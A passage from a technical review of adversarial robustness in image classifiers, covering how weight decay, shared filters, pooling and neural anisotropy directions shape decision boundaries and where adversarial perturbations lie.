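The mismatch between perturbations and margin gains also occurs in a linear model. In the earlier two-component regression example, making the model robust cut the weight on the low-variance component from 10 to 0.1 and left the other weight near 1. For a given score, the margin along the low-variance component becomes 100 times larger, while the other margin barely changes. The worst perturbation against the new model has 99 per cent of its energy along the high-variance component, because the model now barely responds to the low-variance one. Low-frequency perturbations during training may therefore result from the loss of high-frequency features rather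 than cause it.

The two explanations lead to different predictions if the adversary can use only low frequencies during training. If low-frequency perturbations remove high-frequency features, this training should also protect against high-frequency attacks. In the linear model it should not, because the weight on the low-variance component shrinks only when the adversary can exploit that component. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) describes adversarial training restricted to each of four frequency bands. Networks resisted attacks in the band used for training, and training on middle or high frequencies protected against a wider range of attacks than training on low ones. These results fit the linear explanation better, although they do not rule out some effect of the kind Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues propose.

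They also tested how many training images have to change to move the boundary. They took a ResNet-18 with 90 per cent test accuracy, chose 100 of the 50,000 training images at random, and replaced each with an adversarially perturbed version that kept the correct label. After fine-tuning, test accuracy was still 90 per cent. The boundary had moved much further away from the 100 images in the direction of the original perturbation, but had changed far less around 1,000 unmodified images.

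The boundary had to move somewhat because the perturbed images lay on its wrong side, but the distance it moved shows that a few points can support a large part of the boundary near them. The effect was local, unlike the switch in the synthetic data, where all points moved together. The result therefore does not show that a few perturbed images can make a network drop a feature everywhere.

### Why is the network invariant where its data is empty?

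The DenseNet-121 should have stayed sensitive to the high frequencies missing from its training images, according to the frozen-weight argument of Melamed and colleagues. But it was trained with weight decay and shared convolution filters, unlike the networks in their analysis, and the effective size of its initial weights may also have differed.

Weight decay would be enough to explain the result if the network were fully connected. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues list a decay of 0.0005, a momentum of 0.9, batches of 128 and 50 epochs, which is about 19,500 steps. The learning rate rises to 0.21 and falls again, so it averages about 0.105. Momentum carries over nine tenths of each update to the next step, which makes a steady push ten times as effective. Weights on an unused direction would therefore shrink to

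e^(−10 × 0.105 × 0.0005 × 19,500) ≈ e^(−10) ≈ 0.00004

of their initial size. Without momentum, 36 per cent would remain.

*Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) proves a general form of this result. If an input coordinate is zero in every training example, training multiplies its first-layer weights by a constant that depends only on the optimiser's settings. The theorem covers SGD with momentum and weight decay, but not Adam when the decay is added to the gradient, because Adam then rescales each weight's decay separately.

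Weight decay removes only what is left of the initial weights. In the simulation with cluster offsets by Haldar and colleagues, a decay of 0.1 over 500 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 should have cut that remainder to less than 1 per cent. The decay hardly helped, presumably because training itself put weight on the offsets. Low-pass filtering removes everything at high frequencies, including any such offsets.

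The fine-tuning results are harder to attribute to weight decay. Five epochs at a learning rate of 0.01, for example, would leave 91 per cent of the weight on an unused direction, so something else must have changed the network's response in runs this short. Decay could matter more in the 30 epochs that erased the high-pass boundaries, where the learning rate started at 0.05 and fell steadily. If the other settings were the same, about 23 per cent of the weight would remain, which could make the margins about four times as long.

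Shared filters are a likely explanation. A fully connected unit has a separate weight for each of the 3,072 input dimensions, and 2,304 combinations of these weights never receive a gradient from low-pass images. A 3 × 3 filter over three colour channels has only 27 weights. *Flat oceans* (2026) notes that a change to one of them acts at every position in the image.

One row of pixels is enough to show the consequence. A symmetric filter with weights (b, a, b) multiplies a wave of frequency ω by

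a + 2b·cos ω.

The filter's response at any two frequencies determines a and b, and therefore its response at every other frequency. Training on low frequencies thus changes the filter's response at all frequencies, including high ones. This may also be why unseen frequencies slightly improved accuracy.

But weight sharing alone does not make the response to the deleted frequencies small. The smoothing filter (1, 2, 1) multiplies the amplitude of the highest frequency kept in the low-pass images by about 2.2 and that of the highest deleted frequency by only 0.01, while the sharpening filter (−1, 2, −1) multiplies them by 1.8 and 4.0. Whether a convolutional network becomes invariant to the deleted frequencies therefore depends on which filters it learns and how its later layers combine them.

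Convolutional networks do not seem to ignore high frequencies by nature either. In *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) added a faint class-specific signal to the high frequencies of CIFAR-10 images and trained several linear networks with three hidden layers. A network with small shared filters reached 98 per cent accuracy. One with filters of the same size but separate weights at each position reached 55 per cent. A fully connected network reached 41 per cent, about the same as it did without the signal. The experiment suggests that sharing weights across positions makes a network more responsive to high frequencies, but it does not test directions in which the data do not vary, because these images varied at all frequencies.

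The size of the initial weights is the least likely explanation for the DenseNet-121, because the network normalises its layers' outputs, which largely cancels any overall scaling of the initial filters. In other networks, the effects of small initial weights and weight decay can be hard to tell apart. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) trained two-layer ReLU networks on four points. The neurons aligned into two main groups when the initial weights were small and there was no decay, and also when the initial weights were large and there was decay, but not when the initial weights were large and there was no decay.

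The table brings together the experiments on directions in which the training data does not vary.

| Network and data | Unused dimensions | Weight decay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer fully connected, MNIST on 32 components (Melamed and colleagues) | 752 of 784 | None mentioned | Sensitive, less so with smaller initial weights |
| Five-layer fully connected, seven points on a line (Melamed and colleagues) | 1 of 2 | None or 0.01 | Boundary close without decay, far away with it |
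| Ten-layer fully connected, two-feature data with ε = 0 (Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues) | 1 of 100 | None | Nearly invariant |
| DenseNet-121, low-pass CIFAR-10 (Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues) | 2,304 of 3,072 | 0.0005 | Nearly invariant |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST with a grey border (Haldar and colleagues) | All border pixels | None mentioned | Less robust as the border grows |

The apparent invariance in the third row is consistent with the frozen-weight argument, even though that network had no weight decay. With one unused dimension in 100, the formula for two-layer networks gives a typical slope of only about 0.07 along that dimension. At an output of 5, the boundary would be about 70 away, compared with 5 along u₂, so a frozen weight would also look like invariance.

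The last row is a reason not to credit convolution alone. In that network, a fully connected layer follows the convolutions and has separate weights for each part of the border. But Haldar and colleagues did not confine their attacks to the border, so it is unclear how much the border pixels contributed.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

None of these studies trained a convolutional network on filtered images without weight decay, or a fully connected network on filtered images with the weight decay used for the DenseNet-121. Repeating the low-pass experiment with weight decay set to zero would be the most informative single run. If the DenseNet-121 became sensitive to high frequencies, weight decay would be necessary for its invariance. If it stayed invariant, the cause would have to be the architecture or some other part of the training.

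A fuller test would train fully connected networks, networks with unshared local filters, and convolutional networks on the same low-pass images. Each type would be trained with and without weight decay, and with two sizes of initial weights. The test should use plain SGD without normalisation layers and stop all networks at the same training loss. It should compare the margin in the whole unused subspace before and after training, because a response spread thinly over 2,304 dimensions can be hard to detect in a small block of them.

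If weight sharing removes the sensitivity, the convolutional networks should lose it even without weight decay, while the other two kinds of network keep it. If weight decay removes it, all three kinds should lose it with decay and keep it without. For a fully connected network without decay, dividing the first layer's initial weights by ten should make the margin in the unused subspace about ten times larger, as long as the output on the data stays the same.

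As a control, the low-pass images could be rotated so that a random subspace is empty instead of the high frequencies. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (2020) proves that training a fully connected network by gradient descent from Gaussian initial weights treats all rotations of the input alike. The rotation should therefore leave that network's margins unchanged on average, but it could change a convolutional network's margins a great deal.

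Low-pass filtering removes both the variance of high frequencies and their information about the labels. An experiment could separate these effects by randomly swapping the high-frequency parts of training images, which would keep their variance but destroy their relation to the labels. Training would then push the network to suppress its response to them, so even a fully connected network without weight decay should become less sensitive to high frequencies than one trained on low-pass images.

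## Architectures prefer some directions: neural anisotropy directions

Reversing the frequencies in the training images did not exactly reverse the networks' margins. According to *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, this mismatch prompted research on how the architecture itself favours some input directions. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) found in *Neural Anisotropy Directions* that this bias can be strong enough to prevent a convolutional network from learning a feature that predicts every label.

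### A perfect feature that convolutional networks miss

Their test data has one useful direction v of length 1. An input with label y, which is +1 or −1, is

x = εyv + w,

where the noise w has standard deviation σ along every direction perpendicular to v and is zero along v. The inputs are greyscale images of 32 × 32 pixels, so they have 1,024 dimensions, and each training set contains 10,000 of them. In the main experiment ε is 1 and σ is 3. The useful direction then has a variance of 1, compared with 9 along each of the others, and accounts for about 0.01 per cent of the total variance.

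The researchers made a separate data set for each wave in the two-dimensional Fourier basis, which, like the DCT, describes an image as a sum of waves. Logistic regression classified the test images perfectly whichever wave carried the label. The convolutional networks LeNet, VGG, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 did well only for some waves, and DenseNet-121 for only a few. All of them except LeNet fitted their training data almost perfectly, so they must have memorised noise when they did poorly on the test images.

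Logistic regression has an advantage here because it cannot memorise. With 10,000 examples and 1,023 noise directions, a linear model almost certainly cannot fit all the labels from the noise alone, so it needs the useful direction to fit the training data. The ability to memorise is only part of the explanation, because a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 500 neurons, which can memorise, also reached 100 per cent test accuracy in every direction that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tried.

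Without noise, all the convolutional networks except LeNet generalised well, but their accuracy fell as the noise increased. Even with little noise (σ = 0.5), training took much longer for some waves than for others.

The main cause was pooling, which shrinks an image inside the network by replacing each small block of values with a single value, such as their average. Removing all pooling layers improved accuracy and made it roughly equal across frequencies. A network without pooling can represent more functions, so excess capacity alone does not explain the earlier failures.

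### How pooling treats frequencies unequally

Pooling can destroy information about some frequencies by making different waves look the same, an effect called aliasing. Suppose a pooling layer replaces each pair of neighbouring pixels in a row with their average. This multiplies the amplitude of a wave that advances by an angle ω per pixel by cos(ω/2). A wave that advances by π − ω per pixel has the same frequency as the first after pooling, with its amplitude multiplied by sin(ω/2). If the label depends on the first wave, noise in the second mixes with it, and no later layer can separate them.

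Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues prove that after linear pooling, the best accuracy any classifier can achieve is

1 − Q( (√2·ε / 2σ) · γ(ℓ) ), with γ²(ℓ) = S·|m[ℓ]|² / Σₖ |m[ℓ + kM]|².

Here ℓ is the frequency that carries the label, S is the number of values in a block, and M is the number of values left after pooling. The averaging filter multiplies frequency ℓ by m[ℓ], and the sum runs from k = 1 to S − 1 over the frequencies that pooling mixes with ℓ. Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. The factor γ measures the signal's strength relative to the noise mixed into it.

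For pairs of pixels, the accuracy simplifies to 1 − Q((ε/σ)·cot(ω/2)). The table gives this accuracy for ε = 1 and σ = 3, the values used in the main experiment.

| Wavelength in pixels | Share of signal amplitude kept | Share of noise amplitude mixed in | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.995 | 0.10 | 99.96% |
| 16 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 95% |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 79% |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 63% |
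| 2.67 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 55% |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 50% |

For larger blocks, the formula probably somewhat overestimates accuracy, because the proof divides the noise by √S but not the signal. Since S is the same for every frequency, this does not change which frequencies give the highest accuracy.

In a real network, convolutional layers before the pooling can prevent the loss of information by filtering out the harmful noise. A second model shows that pooling can still make some frequencies harder to learn. It multiplies each frequency k of the input by a trainable number φₖ, which represents a stack of convolutional layers, and by the fixed pooling response mₖ. It then combines the frequencies that pooling mixes and applies trainable output weights θ. If φ keeps only the frequency that carries the label, the model reaches the same accuracy whichever frequency that is.

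What differs is the speed of learning. In this model the noise also varies along the useful direction. With squared error and random output weights of variance σ_θ², the average curvature of the loss along φₖ is

2σ_θ²ε²m²[ℓ] (signal, only for k = ℓ) + 2σ_θ²σ²m²[k] (noise, for every k).

As in linear regression, the largest curvature limits the step size. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues therefore compare the signal's curvature with the largest noise curvature:

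ζ(ℓ) = ε²m²[ℓ] / (σ²·max m²).

The network learns the signal quickly when ζ is much larger than 1, but slowly when ζ is about 1 or less, because the noise forces small steps. For averaged pairs with ε = 1 and σ = 0.5, ζ is 4 at the lowest frequency, 2 at a wavelength of 4 pixels and 0.6 at a wavelength of 2.67. The data varies by the same amount along the useful direction in all three cases, so the slowdown comes from the architecture. Low input variance would have a similar effect.

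### Finding the preferred directions before training

Waves were a convenient choice, but an architecture may favour other patterns. Random directions don't reveal these patterns, just as they didn't reveal differences in margins. Accuracy was about the same for nearly all the random directions tested.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues define the neural anisotropy directions (NADs) of an architecture as a set of perpendicular input directions, ranked by how easily the architecture separates data along them. To find these directions without training a network, they consider a data set of two points, x with label +1 and x + v with label −1, which they call a dipole. A network f can separate the points only if its outputs at them differ, and the difference is roughly the slope v·∇f(x).

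At initialization the weights are random, so this slope is random too. Its average square is vᵀGv, where

G = E[∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ]

is the average over random weights. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction vᵀGv/η of random networks have a squared slope of η or more. If vᵀGv is small, few random networks start out anywhere near separating the dipole along v.

Learning speed also depends on the mixed derivative of f with respect to the weights and the input, which measures how much the slope changes when the weights change. The researchers combine this derivative with vᵀGv to bound the initial learning speed. Both arguments give only upper bounds, so a small value implies slow learning at the start, but a large one does not guarantee fast learning. The support for the method therefore comes from experiments.

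The linear pooling model is simple enough to solve by hand. Its slope along frequency k is mₖφₖ times an output weight. The random weights are independent with mean zero, so the slopes at two different frequencies are uncorrelated, and the average squared slope at frequency k is

σ_φ²σ_θ²m²[k],

where σ_φ² is the variance of the φₖ. The eigenvectors of G are therefore the waves themselves, ordered by how well they survive the averaging filter. The mixed derivative gives the same order, with (σ_θ² + σ_φ²/S)·m²[k] in place of this expression. For averaged pairs, the order runs from long waves to short ones, just as in the two analyses of pooling.

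For real architectures, the researchers estimate G numerically:

1. Draw random weights from the architecture's usual initial distribution.
2. Choose an input x. For each pixel i, raise and lower its value by h and estimate the slope as (f(x + heᵢ) − f(x − heᵢ))/(2h), where eᵢ changes only pixel i.
3. Repeat with many draws of the weights and collect the resulting gradients.
4. Compute the principal components of the gradients. In order of decreasing eigenvalue, these are the estimated NADs.

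The procedure needs no training data. For a 32 × 32 image, it takes 2,048 evaluations of the network per draw. The step h was 100, much larger than the noise in the synthetic images, because ordinary gradients did not give meaningful results. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest that large steps capture the coarse shape of the function and hide its local fluctuations. They also computed directions from the mixed derivative. The results were noisier, but the leading directions from the two methods agreed well.

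Each convolutional architecture had its own NADs. DenseNet-121's were not ordered by frequency, and ResNet-18's combined many waves at regularly spaced frequencies. Aliasing would explain such combinations. *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) shows that a linear convolutional network is generally most sensitive to a combination of a few waves, or to a single wave if no layer shrinks the image.

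For logistic regression and for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, G is a multiple of the identity matrix, so no direction is favoured at initialization. *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks* (Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2024) extends this result to deeper fully connected ReLU networks and to convolutional ReLU networks without pooling or skip connections (links that carry a layer's input past it unchanged). The paper also proves that average pooling makes G uneven, which is consistent with the experiment in which removing pooling equalised accuracy.

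### Does the order predict what networks learn?

To test the ordering, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained networks on data sets whose useful direction was an NAD. Accuracy fell steadily from the first NADs to the last, which it had not done with frequency. ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 had the fastest-falling eigenvalues, and their accuracy dropped earliest and most sharply, although they perform best on ordinary photographs. Even when noise was low enough for a network to generalise in every direction, training took longer along later NADs.

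Networks needed fewer training examples when the useful direction was an early NAD, but with a large enough training set, ResNet-18 generalised perfectly whichever direction was useful. The architecture therefore affects how much data a network needs to learn a direction, but does not make any direction impossible to learn.

Two further experiments used CIFAR-10. In one, the researchers added an artificial signal to every training image that identified its class. They set the image's component along a chosen NAD to +0.05 for one class and −0.05 for another, so ten classes required five directions. Two neighbouring NADs, each applied to three colour channels, provided six. They then trained a ResNet-18 on these images and tested it on ordinary ones, which lack the signal.

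Test accuracy was close to normal with the signal on the last NADs but very low with it on the first NADs, because the network had relied on the signal and learned little about the photographs. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues propose that training finds the solution that uses the earliest NADs and ignores features further down the order. The test images, which lack the signal, may exaggerate the difference in accuracy. If natural images vary more along early NADs, their values there are larger and would mislead a network that relied on the signal more than their values along late NADs would.

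The other experiment reversed the order of each image's coordinates in the NAD basis, so that the content of the first direction moved to the last and vice versa. Several convolutional networks were much less accurate on the reversed images, although they still fitted the training data almost perfectly. As with the frequency flip, the data keeps its variances and label information and only its alignment with the architecture changes, so a theory based on variance and label information alone cannot explain the drop in accuracy.

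These results qualify the claim that networks place boundaries only across discriminative directions. When a convolutional network does not learn the perfectly predictive feature but still fits all 10,000 training labels, its boundary must depend on noise that cannot predict the labels of new images. That noise correlates with the training labels by chance, so a linear model fitted to the 1,023 noise directions would account for about a tenth of the variation in those labels. A deep network can fit the rest by memorising individual examples.

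The earlier invariance test, in which only one direction out of 100 was useful, could not reveal this failure because it used a fully connected network and a high-variance feature. Predicting where a boundary will form therefore requires knowing the architecture and the training set size, as well as which directions are discriminative.

### Linearized networks

*What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2021) derives the NADs from a better-understood model, the network's linear approximation around its initial weights. Training this model is similar to linear regression on a fixed set of features, which are the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight. The model needs the fewest examples to learn targets that align with the high-variance features.

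For standard normal inputs and a target that depends linearly on the direction u, they prove that the alignment is

α(u) = ‖E[∇²f(x)]·u‖²,

where ∇²f is the mixed derivative with respect to weights and input, averaged over inputs. The NADs are then the singular vectors of this averaged matrix, in order of decreasing singular value. The slow directions in the input thus correspond to low-variance directions in the space of features, even if the input itself varies equally in all directions.

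Convolutional networks learned linear targets in the predicted order. They were considerably more accurate than their linear approximations, so the theory predicts the ranking of the directions but not the accuracy. With another set of targets, built from the eigenvectors of the linearized model, the theory again predicted the ranking, but the linear approximations were more accurate than the networks. Training a real network changes its features to match the labels, mostly along a single axis. This change makes the network fit the training set much faster, but it led to overfitting on the eigenvector targets.

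### Curved boundaries and transformers

Movahedi and colleagues tested whether the preferences also matter when a curved boundary separates the classes. The two classes formed concentric circles in a plane, with noise in all other directions. A fully connected network could learn the circular boundary in any plane, but a ResNet-18 rarely generalised when the plane was chosen at random. The ResNet-18 succeeded when both axes were well aligned with G. When only one axis was well aligned, it missed the signal along the other and fitted noise in other directions.

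They also studied how training changes G. For a fully connected network with one wide hidden layer, the initial change in G is proportional to S, the data's covariance matrix (for data with mean zero). For a simple linear convolutional network with pooling, it is proportional to GSG, and they conjecture that this holds for architectures in general. On average, the labels do not affect this initial change, because the random weights are as likely to be positive as negative.

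In linear regression, training initially shrinks useless initial weights, but it doesn't change weights along directions in which the data has no variance. If the conjecture is right, pooling can make training affect these directions too. The change along u is proportional to the variance of the data along Gu, which can be positive even when the variance along u is zero, provided that G mixes u with directions in which the data varies. Training could then alter a convolutional network's response to patterns missing from its data, which is consistent with the explanation based on shared filters.

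Movahedi and colleagues also tested a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and lets them exchange information through attention. They removed its normalisation layers to simplify the analysis. Its initial G was uneven, like that of the convolutional networks with pooling. They then labelled CIFAR-10 images by their position along single eigenvectors of GSG, using linear, quadratic and wave-shaped rules. All the networks fitted the training labels, but the transformer, LeNet and ResNet-18 were less accurate on new images when the labels depended on later eigenvectors. Accuracy fell more sharply for the more complex rules. The order of the eigenvectors depends on both the architecture and the variance of the data, so the test does not separate their effects.

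Floros, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dragotti (2025), in *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models*, extended the idea to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. They computed the principal directions of a randomly initialized model's outputs instead of its input gradients, and trained models on data that varied along only one of these directions. Convolutional models and diffusion transformers both reproduced the data best along the directions with the smallest eigenvalues, whereas classifiers learn best along those with the largest.

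Their analysis of a linear model suggests this happens because random fluctuations in the training updates are proportional to the eigenvalue, so training settles more steadily where the eigenvalue is small. They note that the two settings are not directly comparable and leave the contrast for further research.

They also prove that a transformer that processes an image as T patches has at most T distinct eigenvalues. A 16 × 16 image has 256 directions, but there are at most 64 distinct eigenvalues with 2 × 2 patches and at most 16 with 4 × 4 patches. They interpret this as a weaker directional preference than in convolutional networks. All the experiments used small models, and which images a model tends to generate does not show how a classifier responds to perturbations.

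### From generalization to robustness

The NAD experiments measure accuracy on new inputs from the same distribution, not adversarial robustness. The method of computing NADs also differs from the adversarial setting. It uses untrained networks and steps of 100, while an adversarial perturbation is small and exploits the local shape of a trained network.

Ortiz-Jimenez, Modas and colleagues (2021) provide the most direct link in *A neural anisotropic view of underspecification in deep learning*. They gave ResNet-18 two-channel images in which each channel contained a feature that was enough to classify every image, with values of ±1 in the first channel and ±0.5 in the second. A boundary that uses both features in the best proportion lies √(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.12 from every point, whereas one that uses only the weaker feature lies 0.5 away.

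When both features lay on early NADs, the network learned roughly the boundary with the widest margin. When one lay on a late NAD, the network often used only the other feature. Moving the stronger feature to a late NAD can therefore more than halve the distance to the boundary in this plane, without changing either feature's strength. A fully connected network's boundary did not depend on the NADs. The researchers looked only at the plane containing the two features, so the boundary may have been even closer along some noise directions.

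Another experiment sorted CIFAR-10 images into two classes and added an extra channel containing a single linear feature that perfectly predicted the class. A fully connected network always used the extra channel. LeNet and ResNet-18 used it when the feature lay on an early NAD, but otherwise relied on the photographs, even though these gave lower accuracy and required a more complex boundary. The noise levels were chosen to make this switch clear. The switch changes which pixels the prediction depends on, so it also changes which perturbations can alter the prediction, but the experiment did not test this with attacks.

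Melamed and colleagues show that two-layer fully connected networks keep their initial slope along unused directions after training, so G describes the trained network more directly there. The initial slope is equally large in all directions in those networks, but in a network with pooling it can be much smaller along late NADs, so the network may be nearly invariant to some patterns before training begins.

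This could partly explain why the DenseNet-121 trained on low-pass images was so insensitive to high frequencies. Testing it would require measuring the same network's margins before training, relative to the size of its outputs. A small initial slope cannot by itself keep a network insensitive to high frequencies when the training data contains them, because the DenseNet-121 trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images developed boundaries in those directions.

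Other parts of the architecture can favour high frequencies. Ortega Caro and colleagues argue that convolutional networks have high-frequency adversarial perturbations because they use small filters. By the uncertainty principle of Fourier analysis, a filter that covers only a few pixels must respond to a wide band of frequencies. The perturbations of vision transformers were much less concentrated at high frequencies, but the transformers were about as vulnerable overall as the convolutional networks.

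## Where adversarial perturbations lie, and attacks confined to a few directions

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose a set of directions and measured how far an input must move along them to change the prediction. Another method is to find the shortest perturbation in any direction that changes the prediction, then measure how much of it lies along each direction. For a linear classifier, the shortest perturbation is parallel to the weight vector, so this method shows how much of the weight vector lies along each direction.

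### The spread over principal components

Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, made this measurement on convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 (with and without data augmentation), CINIC-10 and SVHN. For each of the four tasks, Mouton took the most accurate network, the least accurate one and the one in the middle, and used a version of DeepFool to find the nearest boundary point for 10,000 images. Mouton then scaled each image's perturbation so that its largest coefficient was 1, and calculated each component's share by adding up the absolute values of its coefficients over all images.

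| Components | Variance they hold | Joint share of the perturbation | Share of each component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading | First 70% | Less than about 1% | Small |
| Middle | Next 29% | Roughly 20 to 60% | Largest, with spikes at some components |
| Last | Final 1% | 40 to 80% | Small |

The leading components' share is tiny partly because there are so few of them. On CIFAR-10, 98 of the 3,072 components hold 90 per cent of the variance, so fewer than 98 hold 70 per cent, and a random perturbation would also have at most about 3 per cent of its total there. The per-component figures in the last column are more informative. They show that the networks respond most strongly in the middle of the spectrum, and less to the strongest and faintest variation in the data.

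The large joint share of the last components also calls for caution, because Mouton summed absolute coefficients, which gives more weight to many small values than squared length does. Suppose a perturbation has 200 coefficients of size 1 on the middle components and 2,500 of size 0.1 on the last components. The last components then account for 56 per cent of the sum of absolute values but only 11 per cent of the squared length. To first order, the squared length determines how much they contribute to the change in score.

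*Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples* (Jere, Herbig et al., 2020) computed principal components within a single image, treating its 224 rows as the data set. The components therefore describe how the rows of that image vary, not how images differ from one another. The study removed the lowest-variance components one at a time until the network's prediction changed, then recorded how many were left and how confident the network was at that point. A simple classifier used these two numbers to separate adversarial from ordinary images. The tests covered three ImageNet networks and three attacks, with 100 adversarial images per combination. The classifier was right 94.81 per cent of the time on the combination it had trained on, and 93.36 per cent on average across all combinations.

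This is weak evidence about where perturbations lie, because attacks such as DeepFool stop just beyond the decision boundary. The scores of two classes are almost tied there, so nearly any loss of detail can reverse the prediction. An ordinary image equally close to a boundary might give the same result on this test.

### Networks are vulnerable where they classify

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, found that adversarial perturbations exploit directions relevant to the task, even if they mostly avoid the strongest variation in images. The researchers moved images to the boundary of each class, averaged the curvature of the boundary over many images, and sorted the input directions by curvature. Moving along the most curved directions changed the class scores in almost the same way for every image. For example, adding or subtracting the pattern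 for one such direction made the network classify a bird as a frog. Moving a long way along the flattest directions hardly changed any score.

They then projected the images onto some of these directions and classified the results with the unchanged networks. A fairly small number of highly curved directions often preserved most of the accuracy on both training and test images, while the flattest directions were of little use. When they decomposed perturbations from three kinds of attack, the perturbations had larger components in the subspaces that were more useful for classification. They found the same accuracy pattern, including on ImageNet, when they took the directions from a collection of DeepFool perturbations instead of from the curvature.

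The test accuracy matters because fitted label noise and leftover initial weights can both make a network sensitive, but neither would help it classify new images. The directions that many perturbations share must therefore carry real label information. Jetley and colleagues add that training and test accuracy diverge mainly over the less vulnerable directions, which counts against Tanay and Griffin's hypothesis that overfitting causes the adversarial examples of deep networks. However, each perturbation also has a part that others do not share, which could still come from noise.

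If vulnerability and accuracy depend on the same directions, deleting some of those directions should reduce both. Jetley and colleagues tested this with AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on 2,000 ImageNet images. Before passing each image to the network, they shrank it and enlarged it again, which removes fine detail. They generated the perturbations with DeepFool attacks on the network without this step.

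| Side length after shrinking | Accuracy | Changed by the original perturbation | Changed at 3 times the length | Changed at 10 times the length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 pixels (no shrinking) | 57.75 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 pixels | 55.80 | 32.75 | 88.95 | 97.65 |
| 150 pixels | 53.50 | 35.55 | 77.90 | 95.65 |
| 100 pixels | 48.10 | 41.65 | 59.95 | 88.30 |

Shrinking the images is a weaker defence than it first appears. It stops about two thirds of the original perturbations and lowers accuracy by two percentage points, but lengthening the same perturbations restores most of their effect. Even at ten times the original length, they are only about 2 per cent as long as a typical image. When the attack accounted for the shrinking step, it was as effective as before. The values in the third column rise as the images get smaller, probably because the column includes every prediction that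 differs from the one for the original image, even those that shrinking alone would have changed.

### How both findings can hold

The two results fit together if the useful directions that networks are most sensitive to have modest variance. A linear model trained from zero shows why one would expect this. Suppose that several components all correlate equally with labels of ±1, with correlation r. The average product cₖ is then r√λₖ, and after training time t the weight along component k is

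wₖ = r(1 − e^(−λₖt))/√λₖ.

When the variance is large, the weight is close to r/√λₖ, which is small because a small weight is enough for a strongly varying input. When the variance is very low, the weight is about rt√λₖ, which is small because training has hardly changed it yet. The weight is largest in between, where λₖ is about 1.26/t. The table shows the weights and contributions of three components at t = 126, in units of r.

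| Variance | Weight | Typical contribution to the score of a natural input | Share of the shortest perturbation's squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2% |
| 0.01 | 7.2 | 0.72 | 95% |
| 0.0001 | 1.3 | 0.013 | 3% |

The first component contributes most to the score, but the perturbation barely moves the input along it. The second component also helps classification, and a step along it changes the score seven times as much as a step of the same length along the first. Projecting onto the perturbation's main direction would therefore preserve much of the classifier's accuracy, as Jetley and colleagues found, while the first component would account for only a tiny share of the perturbation, as Mouton found.

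Fitted label noise would produce a peak in the same place, because its standard deviation, before accounting for early stopping, is also proportional to 1/√λₖ. Distinguishing noise from label information therefore requires the projection experiments, not just the position of the peak. Initial weights would add a small, even response along all the faint components, which could explain part of their large combined share. In this model, the peak also moves towards fainter components as training continues. Measuring the same network at several stages would test that.

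Jetley and colleagues measured how much of the images' length each subspace contained, though they did not sort their directions by variance. On MNIST and CIFAR images, perturbations confined to a subspace were shorter when the subspace contained more of the image. This suggests that the shared directions are not among those that contain the least of the images' length. However, adding directions to a subspace would, to some extent, increase how much of the image it contains and shorten the perturbations anyway.

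### Attackers who can only query a model

Many attackers can submit inputs to a model and see its outputs, but cannot compute its gradient. They have to estimate a good direction from the outputs, and estimating the full gradient takes roughly as many queries as there are input dimensions. Searching only m of the d dimensions takes fewer queries but requires a longer perturbation. The length grows by a factor of about √(d/m) for a random subspace, as in Fawzi and colleagues' rule, and by much less for a subspace that contains the directions the network uses.

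Keeping only the lowest eighth of the frequencies, horizontally and vertically, in a 224 × 224 ImageNet image leaves 2,352 of its 150,528 dimensions. A perturbation confined to a random subspace of that size would have to be eight times as long as an unrestricted one to have the same effect. If the low frequencies held half of the gradient's squared length, a perturbation confined to them would have to be only 1.4 times as long.

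Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues use this argument to explain why attacks restricted to low frequencies need fewer queries. Their ImageNet networks had small margins at low frequencies, so an attacker who searches only there can still find small adversarial perturbations. If they are right, low-frequency searches should help less on CIFAR-10, where margins varied little with frequency. High-frequency searches should work better than low-frequency ones against a network trained on frequency-flipped ImageNet images.

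Random directions can also work if the budget is large enough. Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2023), in *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, cite an attack on ImageNet networks that changed as few as 1,665 randomly chosen coordinates and succeeded more than 98.6 per cent of the time. They derive conditions under which a subspace V contains short adversarial perturbations for many inputs at once. For two classes separated by the sign of a score f, the conditions are:

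- For all but a fraction δ of inputs, the part of the gradient that lies in V has at least α times the gradient's full length.
- For all but a fraction γ of inputs, the gradient is at least β long.
- The gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, so the boundary is not too curved.
- The perturbation length ε is at most αβ/L.

Within V, perturbations of length ε can then change at least a share

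P(f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ αε/2) − δ − γ

of the positive predictions. The probability is the share of positively classified inputs whose estimated distance to the boundary is at most αε/2.

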